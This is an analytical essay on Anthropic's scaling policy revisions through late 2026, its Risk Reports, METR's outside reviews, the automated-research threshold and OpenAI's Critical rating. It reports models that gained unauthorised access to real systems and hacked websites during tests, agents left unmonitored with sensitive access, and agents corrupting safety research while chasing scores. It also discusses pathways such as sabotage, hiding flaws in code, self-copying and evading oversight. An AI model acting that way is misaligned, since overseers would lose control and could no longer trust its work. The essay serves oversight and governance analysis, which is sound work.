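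Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 at Anthropic, agrees that its biggest change is the move away from the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund report that he stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took and considers sufficient regulation unlikely. Critics reply that the old commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Some say they have lost trust in the company because it made the commitment look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund agree that many people understood it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. In response to Karnofsky's point about regulation, they argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

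The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could require very costly safeguards or a pause. Now the company can publish a report saying that the risk is high and carry on. This makes it easier for Anthropic to be candid, but it also reduces the pressure to act on what it finds. Williams and Freund expect such a report to attract less scrutiny than a broken promise would.

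Their three options leave out a middle course, in which Anthropic would keep the stronger safeguards as its default and publish its reasons whenever it departed from them, much as UK companies must when they use the true and fair override. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from demanding safeguards and needed a reason to lower them, whereas it now starts from more modest ones and adds others if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The exception in version 2.0 might have led to the same safeguards in practice, but outsiders would have had a fixed standard to compare them with.

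Anthropic has promised to report on whether it meets each of the safety goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls the goals "not hard commitments" and says it will try not to weaken one merely because it cannot reach it. By April it had met two. One was to launch its security research projects. Meeting that goal shows little about whether the projects will work, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for them. It keeps old versions of the roadmap online, so anyone can see when a goal has changed.

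### Who approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's experts draft each report and collect comments from colleagues, and usually from outsiders they trust. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. Afterwards, they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the LTBT.

The RSO also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so one of the two people who approve an assessment also interprets the rules for approving it. Staff who suspect the RSO of breaking the policy can report this to a member of the board. But an RSO who interprets a vague phrase in a convenient way may not have broken the policy.

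Anthropic's policy now requires less formal internal criticism of its risk reports. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each report. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". People independent of a report's writers may still read every draft, but the policy no longer requires this. The changelog lists a change to internal feedback under version 3.1 and describes that update as mostly a clarification.

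The executives need permission only if an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. In that case, both the board and the LTBT must approve the report, and Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Either body can veto the report, which neither could do under the similar exception in version 2.0.

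But the executives have some control over when this rule applies. They need no approval if they judge the risk acceptable without making any comparison, or if they conclude that the comparison played only a minor role. The policy gives no test for a major role, so the RSO presumably interprets that phrase too. The board and the LTBT receive the report either way and could object that the executives had misdescribed their reasoning, but the policy gives them no explicit power to settle the dispute.

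### What a freedom to pause adds

Version 3.0 listed three situations involving competitors and gave Anthropic a duty in each. Two of these duties can require a delay. Both concern *highly capable* models, which in version 3.4 means models that Anthropic has concluded cross the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the danger is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is well protected, it must match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay until it does.

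Neither duty would apply if Anthropic and two rivals all had highly capable models and only one of the rivals was careful, because Anthropic would not be in the lead and its competitors would not all be well protected. Stronger safeguards may matter most in that situation.

Readers asked whether the list left Anthropic free to pause in other situations. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that the listed commitments do not rule out other cautious steps. Its note on the change said this was also true of version 3.0.

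Without the sentence, an executive under pressure to release a model could have wrongly argued that the list was complete and that a pause it didn't cover went against the policy. A worried employee can now point to the sentence and ask whether anyone has considered pausing. The sentence gives the company no new power, because the company could already stop its own work.

If the policy imposed a duty to pause whenever, say, two senior safety researchers objected in writing, that employee would know when it applied and could report a breach. "Strongly consider" has no such trigger, and a leader who spent five minutes thinking about a pause could claim to have complied. However, a policy that imposes a duty has to describe the danger in advance, while discretion also covers dangers that nobody foresaw.

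The choice also affects what outsiders can learn. A voluntary pause is quite good evidence that a company's leaders are worried, because no rule required it. Outsiders learn nothing when the leaders don't pause, but Anthropic could fix this with little effort by recording each serious proposal to pause and summarising the outcome in its next Risk Report.

Anthropic has used this freedom at least once, on a small scale. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. None of the three listed situations required the pause, because they all concern competitors.

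### Nine times, or eighty-one

Anthropic has defined the automated-research threshold three times. It now matters more than any other threshold in the policy because the duties to delay and to commission an outside review depend on it.

In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling either the speed of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic meant the speed of progress, which is much harder to double because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for chips and for experiments to finish.

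A footnote in version 3.4 gives an example. In an ordinary year, computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Two such years in a row give

9 × 9 = 81.

Doubling the rate of progress therefore means growing 81-fold in one year, whereas doubling the yearly figure would give only 18-fold growth. If the chip supply still only triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient that year instead of three times. That is three years' progress in methods, so AI would have to triple the speed of work on them.

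Under version 3.4, AI does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose that effective computing power would now grow only threefold a year without AI tools, and that the tools keep it growing ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since two years of threefold growth also give a ninefold increase, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this case because the slowdown might continue to cancel out the help from AI, and it wants to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI builds better AI at an increasing speed. But the slowdown might be temporary. If a chip shortage had caused it and then ended, progress could speed up suddenly at a company whose research already depended heavily on AI.

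Under version 3.4, a model can cross the threshold in either of two ways. The first is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

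Both quoted phrases favour caution on paper, since Anthropic may act on a forecast without waiting for the doubling and need not prove that AI caused it. But nobody outside the company can observe what its leaders expect. If the leaders do not forecast a doubling, a critic cannot easily show that they should have, and honest people may disagree about what is plausible.

The baseline leaves just as much room. If effective computing power grew 60-fold in a year, the rate of progress relative to an ordinary year would be

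ln 60 / ln 9 ≈ 1.86,

just short of a doubling. If an ordinary year brought sevenfold growth instead, the ratio would be about 2.10 and Anthropic would have met that part of the test. A modest disagreement about history, or about what would have happened without AI, could therefore decide the result. In August Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold, relying partly on estimates of acceleration that METR later reviewed.

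Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording hard to parse but acceptable. He was more worried about the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In version 3.0 it covered AI that could significantly help expert-backed teams, but since version 3.3 it has covered AI that can replace the scarce specialists such a project would otherwise need. Mowshowitz thought this a reasonable main scenario but feared that Anthropic would overlook other routes to the same weapons. The revision also made the threshold stricter in one respect, since it now requires potential damage only comparable to that of COVID-19 rather than far beyond it.

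He expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat a model that seems dangerous as if it had crossed a threshold when it technically has not. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far, but he wants companies to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to matter, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the crossing should not count.

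### When an outside review becomes compulsory

Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

Combining the conditions makes some sense, since anyone can criticise a complete report. But publication doesn't ensure that a qualified person will spend weeks on a long technical document, or that Anthropic will answer questions about it. Requiring a highly capable model also delays compulsory review until Anthropic believes its models could replace its research staff or are dramatically accelerating AI progress. By then, the models may have been dangerous in other ways for a while.

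The first condition depends on the company's own finding. The second is harder for executives to avoid, because the chief executive, the RSO, the board or the LTBT can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. Many employees also see the full text and can object. Version 3.4 reduced that group from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, and the rest receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for the change.

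Since version 3.2, the LTBT has been able to bypass both conditions and request a review of all or part of a report. This is a substantial improvement because someone other than the executives can now start a review, whatever the executives have concluded about a model. The LTBT also approves the choice of reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. But the review it requests can be private, and it had requested none for the August report. Mowshowitz urged it to request one next time.

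A compulsory review may also come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and asks for the reviewers' public comments within 30 days. It hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report, but does not yet require this. Different reviewers may read different sections, so perhaps none of them will judge the whole argument. Reviewers must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish criticism of the report, the redactions and the company's conduct.

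METR's voluntary review of the February report benefited from access to unpublished material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also draws on material from an earlier review, including five passages that the public could not read, a draft internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions. Because Anthropic planned to amend its report, METR (2026) published one review of the original and another that anticipated the changes. It advised people to read the review of the original, so correcting the report would not erase the criticism.

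### The August report and misalignment nobody has found

Anthropic's Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and describes the company's position on 15 July. Only Anthropic's staff used its most capable model at the time, which it called Model 2. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because this one disclosed alarming things the company could have kept to itself.

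The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against bioweapon requests, part of its ASL-3 safeguards, were off for contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic published its February Risk Report during those eleven months. The disclosure supports regular reporting, but it also shows that a company can believe for months that a safeguard is working when part of it is not.

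Most news coverage led with misalignment. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. It raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". This was a cautious use of judgment, but it placed little burden on the company because the policy defines neither rating and requires no extra safeguards for either.

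To reach that estimate, Anthropic divided the expected catastrophic harm R from misalignment into three parts:

R = R(listed) + R(unlisted) + R(engineered).

The first part covers accidental misalignment that causes harm through one of eight listed pathways. For example, a model might sabotage safety research, hide flaws in code to help a later model, or copy itself to outside computers. The second covers accidental misalignment that causes harm in some other way, and the third covers misalignment that a person or another AI deliberately creates.

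Anthropic then divided the harm from listed pathways by whether it already knew about the misalignment. It further divided severe problems it did not know about by whether they would appear in many situations or only a few. For each type, it multiplied the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would be expected to cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The difficult step is estimating the probability of misalignment that nobody has detected.

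Anthropic's central claim is that its models probably lack strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to get round the oversight it relies on. If so, a misaligned model would usually leave traces, and the fact that staff have found none of a severe kind is reassuring. The strength of that reassurance depends on the chance d that staff would have noticed a problem. If they first thought there was a probability m of severe hidden misalignment, then after finding nothing they should lower it to

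m(1 − d) / (m(1 − d) + 1 − m).

A 90 per cent chance of noticing would lower the probability from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, while a 30 per cent chance would lower it only to about 7 per cent.

Noticing requires a model to leave evidence and a person or monitoring system to look at it. Even a model that is bad at hiding its actions can go unnoticed if nobody checks its logs. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old tests after OpenAI's troubles that summer. The August report also discloses a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. If a misaligned model leaves evidence nine times in ten but staff check only half of it, d falls to 45 per cent and the remaining probability is nearly 6 per cent.

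Anthropic's partial answer is that a model would usually have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, so monitoring only some of its activity would probably catch at least one attempt. This argument is stronger for repeated sabotage than for a single escape. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself elsewhere, or repair the damage if one did.

The assessment of risk from unlisted pathways depends on another claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic argues that it searched carefully for ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe and that the eight pathways cover those it could identify. Version 2.0 had required a compelling case that the company was not overlooking a serious threat. Version 3 requires only that each report explain how Anthropic chose which catastrophic risks to assess, so Anthropic went further than the new policy required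 when it argued that its list was sufficient.

Mowshowitz rejected the claim. He considered the list useful and necessary, but thought that defences against eight dangers were little evidence of protection against an unexpected one, because Anthropic had designed them with those eight in mind. To show that its defences work more generally, Anthropic would need to test them on dangers its staff had not considered when building them. An outside team could invent such scenarios and keep them secret until the test.

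He also thought the report defined the problem too narrowly, because it focuses on models that do harm intentionally. In his view, much of the damage in OpenAI's July incidents was a side effect of models pursuing other aims. An agent that corrupts safety research while trying to get a better score may do as much harm as one that sets out to sabotage it.

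## September to December 2026: judgment in use and under outside review

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that its models still fell short of its threshold for automated research. On 10 November it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. Between the two statements, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company examining evidence, most of which they could not share. Later in November Anthropic delayed training its next model, although no rule required it to. Meanwhile, an OpenAI model triggered the firmest rule in that company's framework.

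### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic can meet the threshold if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the company's production code, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes. Anthropic also reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

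Anthropic based this on *leading indicators*, early signs of faster research. Benchmark scores are lagging indicators because they reflect research done months earlier. In May, METR had found that Anthropic's survey of 16 employees proved very little, and had advised the company to report more leading indicators.

Anthropic's private version of the report expressed more uncertainty than the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public version learned that the figure was under 2 but could not tell how close it was.

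METR had access to both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), it calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 per cent, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. If the estimate has a typical error of 20 per cent in either direction, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 47 per cent. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat, but a reader told only that the company was below 2 would be unlikely to guess that the odds were close to even.

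A factor above 2 would not have been enough on its own to show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which has other conditions, including that further acceleration seems likely. METR concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July, the date the report describes. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not.

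METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. This is consistent with METR's view of the threshold as an early warning, which should go off while the risk is still low. The disputed question, whether Anthropic had crossed a line that brings extra duties, was therefore separate from whether the models were dangerous.

The policy requires an outside review only once a model has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic's conclusion that none had also meant that nobody outside had to check that conclusion. METR was able to question it only because Anthropic had invited METR in anyway.

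### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published a second, broader study on the same day. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how fast Anthropic's models were improving by the autumn and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

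Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it was more open than METR expected. METR saw benchmark scores for models the company had never released, and the dates when most employees got access to each one. Those dates matter because a model can speed up research from the day staff start using it, even if it is never released. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so its findings depend on the scores Anthropic had recorded.

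The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before October 2025 and since then.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Main estimate, allowing for error in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other analysis choices, such as how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
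| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The third row gives the most reason to doubt any single figure. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, but the choice between them could turn a large acceleration into almost none. The 95 per cent interval in the second row does not include this uncertainty.

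METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the fourth row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the change. But scores from newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

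Most, but not all, of the team settled on a doubling. They limited this to well-specified tasks, which can be clearly defined and automatically graded. METR accepted that progress on messier work might be slower. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in a year as in the previous two.

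### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had been increasing its training compute faster. It thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The interviews gave mixed evidence. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight, and even an accurate one would be weak evidence of the whole company's pace.

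The share that comes from AI matters because Anthropic's threshold compares actual progress with the progress the company would expect without much help from AI. Let g be the current pace divided by the old one, and a the share of the increase that AI explains. Without AI, the pace would be 1 + (1 − a)(g − 1), so AI has multiplied it by

g / [1 + (1 − a)(g − 1)].

With METR's main estimate of 1.9 and its guess of 80 per cent, this gives 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. To reach 2 with the same share, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one, near the top of the range METR would not have found surprising. The calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old pace, and would give a higher figure if AI had already been helping before October 2025. Still, someone could accept METR's headline of "about twice as fast" and reasonably deny that AI had yet doubled the pace of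 progress.

The case for expecting a doubling soon was stronger. METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back progress. It understood that AI could not yet make very important contributions to model training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this might change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, might be less than a year away. He allowed that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could still appear.

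### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's two November reviews, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the removed information. In the broader study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. The table listed "forecasts of metrics for future models", among other items. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who could see it might reach a different conclusion.

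Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and now its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers would have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

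McCandlish's reason has some force. A description of which research methods had sped up most would be useful to a competitor, and if fast progress is the danger, spreading those methods could add to it. But the same reason could justify hiding almost any good evidence of acceleration, since the best evidence tends to show where the acceleration comes from.

It is a poor reason for the gap between the two versions of the August report. Learning that Anthropic thought a factor above 2 was plausible wouldn't help anyone build a better model. The company also let METR publish that admission in November, along with the 1.97 figure. It is hard to see how the admission would have been more sensitive in August, though it may have been.

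The two reviews give the public useful but limited information. An independent team read the private report and was able to say publicly that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. It also checked Anthropic's reasoning against internal records and rejected one explanation for the speed-up. Readers can follow the benchmark analysis in outline and see how widely the answers vary, but they cannot examine the evidence that led METR from that range to a judgment of about 2. They have to trust METR that the evidence supports that figure.

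Timing also limits the reviews. METR published its review 113 days after the date that the August report describes. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old pace, it made more progress in that time than it previously would have in seven months.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to go public that autumn, and US law requires companies doing so to warn investors about important risks. Its filings show its view of the threshold changing over about two weeks.

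| Date | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not recognise a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to recognise one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

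The third entry comes from the system card for Mythos 5.2 and the others from the share-sale filings. The card and the final filing, dated a day apart, are consistent. Anthropic said it based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The system card covers a single model, which Anthropic did not think was close to replacing its research staff.

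METR's reviews appeared on 5 November, between the second and third entries. They may have influenced the determination, but Anthropic had already written that the threshold was close and had its own data.

There is a good argument for letting a company act on what it expects. If progress speeds up suddenly and benchmarks take months to show it, a threshold based on benchmarks will always be triggered late. Anthropic admitted on 2 November that it had missed an acceleration before, so this worry is not just theoretical. That month, its leaders made a finding using the wording that let them act on a forecast. That wording had looked like a way to avoid a finding, because nobody outside the company could prove what they expected.

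The same wording leaves outsiders very little to examine, whether they think the determination was premature or overdue. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts of this kind but could not share them.

It is not obvious that commercial pressure worked against the determination. An investor may read "our research is about to go twice as fast" as good news, and admitting to crossing the safety threshold committed Anthropic to much less under version 3 of the policy than it would have under version 2. Nothing suggests that these incentives affected the decision. Still, we cannot count the determination as strong evidence of caution merely because a company with a product to sell announced it.

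### Which model crossed the line?

The determination's effect under Anthropic's own policy is also uncertain. The duties to delay a model and to commission an outside review apply only once a particular model has crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold because of models that did not exist yet. On a literal reading, there was still no highly capable model, so none of those duties had begun.

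Another reading is that once progress is fast enough to meet the threshold, the models driving it count as exceeding it. That would fit the policy's purpose better, since the models that help to build a more powerful successor are the ones already in use. Earlier versions of the filing stated that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The company removed that statement on 10 November, which makes its position less clear, though the system card had included much the same statement about Mythos 5.2 the previous day.

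Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Its plans for this stage include an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. The need for this is clear from its warning to investors that, as AI takes over more of the work, there may be parts of it that no group of humans can understand and control.

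Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages. A reader who followed the company's safety policy but not its share sale could easily have missed the determination. But the filing was an unusually serious place to make such a statement, because investors can sue over material errors in a prospectus.

When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December, version 3.4 from July was still current. The company had declared the threshold met three weeks earlier and had not issued a new version that moved it. Mowshowitz had feared that companies would move a threshold when crossing it seemed harmless. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary on that page, so the company could still move the threshold later.

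### Reviewers who stay

METR reviewed Anthropic's work under three different arrangements in 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the February report. It could also have vetoed the review of the August report's section on misalignment, which METR published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe this later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as fairly lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic removed nothing, and its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

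Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

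| Arrangement | What the reviewers can see | What the company can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of misalignment | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither |
| METR's November reviews | The internal report, other internal data and staff interviews, though Anthropic could refuse requests | Redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did |
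| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
| Assessors embedded at OpenAI | What falls within a scope agreed with each organisation | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but cut nothing from it, whereas it cut a great deal from the November study. This is probably because the October reviewers had seen little that was secret. As access improves, reviewers learn more that a company wants to protect, and the rules on redaction come to matter more to their independence than a veto. METR did most of its work for the November study before Anthropic promised to keep redactions narrow, so the next major report will be a better test of that promise.

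The most important difference between the two companies may be the scope of outside review. In the imagined case of the model that passes its tests, the biologist noticed something that nobody had asked her to look for. An assessor with an employee's access might come across her notes or hear about them in conversation. An assessor with an agreed list of questions might never have a reason to see them. A scope can be broad, and OpenAI has brought in four organisations with different specialities, which may together notice more than one would. But a company that helps set the scope also helps determine what unexpected findings an assessor could make.

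Anthropic compared its new reviewers to bank examiners stationed permanently inside a bank. The comparison fits their access but not their authority. A bank examiner's regulator can demand documents and order the bank to change its practices. METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation, and if they found a determination badly wrong, they could publish their disagreement but could not reverse the determination. METR is funded by donations, which gives its staff some financial independence.

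### Anthropic delays a model

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced further steps on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim was to ensure safety and security measures keep up with development. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

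Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He still thought that stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thought developers had to slow down enough to get through the coming period safely. He meant the steps to demonstrate principles that he wanted lawmakers to adopt, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

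This is the kind of freedom Anthropic reserved in April, when it added to its policy that it might pause even where no commitment required it. Amodei called the steps voluntary and unilateral, and did not attribute them to the threshold determination three weeks earlier. The policy's duties to delay depend on what competitors are doing.

They are a little at odds with the argument Anthropic gave in February for dropping its old promises, that a developer who pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. Amodei answers with what he calls the "Race to the Top". He believes that other companies copy responsible practices when good job candidates start choosing employers because of them, and that this works best when the company setting the example is in the lead. If he is right, a short delay by Anthropic could reduce the risk from its rivals as well as its own. Six weeks is also much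 shorter than the open-ended pause the old policy seemed to promise, so the two positions are compatible. Still, they suggest that acting alone was never quite as futile as the February argument implied.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length. This is probably partly because Anthropic's staff can keep finding better methods through smaller-scale research while the large training run waits. The 14-day rule also appears to have a small effect. If a new model speeds up research by 10 per cent, going without it for 14 days sets research back by about a day and a half.

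The estimate is a fair response to the claim that the delay will noticeably slow the approach of dangerous AI. It is a less complete measure of the delay's value, because Anthropic also meant to use the time for security and alignment work. Fixing a serious weakness before training a more powerful model could be worth far more than three days. Outsiders could judge this only if they knew what Anthropic intended to fix and whether it succeeded.

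The standard for deciding when to resume is similarly open. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". "We" here means Anthropic's leaders. Since they chose the delay freely, no rule requires them to ask anyone before lengthening it, ending it in January, or ending it sooner. They have announced a date, so they would lose some credibility by starting early if anyone noticed. The public can't see training happen, but the METR staff inside the company would be well placed to notice.

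The release pause is easier to monitor because the public can see whether a new model goes on sale. It also costs more than the precautions Anthropic took in 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and released the model the same day. How much more will depend on how long the pause lasts, and Anthropic has not set an end date.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework gave it less freedom on paper. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported. The company then rated the model Critical under version 2, although it was already rewriting the framework.

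OpenAI treated the model as having crossed the threshold because it was unsure whether it had, as it did with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. The possible consequences were much greater this time, because the earlier models' High rating had required only extra safeguards.

By December the rating covered two models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside evidence supported it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both on its hardest simulated company network and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). With safeguards switched off, both models broke into the network without help in every run they completed, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

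The test was easier for the models in some ways, because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. But the institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, and it considered the result consistent with OpenAI's rating. This is a firmer check than METR could make at Anthropic, where the reviewers worked from recorded scores for unreleased models. The safeguards were off, however, so the test measured what the models could do but could not show how well the safeguards worked.

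A Critical rating does not permanently bar a model from release, and OpenAI went on to release GPT-6 Astra and develop GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether this followed the framework depends on what safeguards OpenAI had specified by then and whether they were adequate. Under version 2, OpenAI's leadership was responsible for judging their adequacy, though the board could reverse its decision.

The scope of the halt is also open to interpretation. In August OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. "Further development" could mean work on the model in question, in which case holding back other runs went beyond the rule, or all work towards more capable models, in which case a partial pause fell short. Outsiders can see that OpenAI slowed down, and an outside laboratory has confirmed that the danger behind the rating was real, but it was up to OpenAI's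 leaders to decide when the safeguards were adequate and the halt could end.
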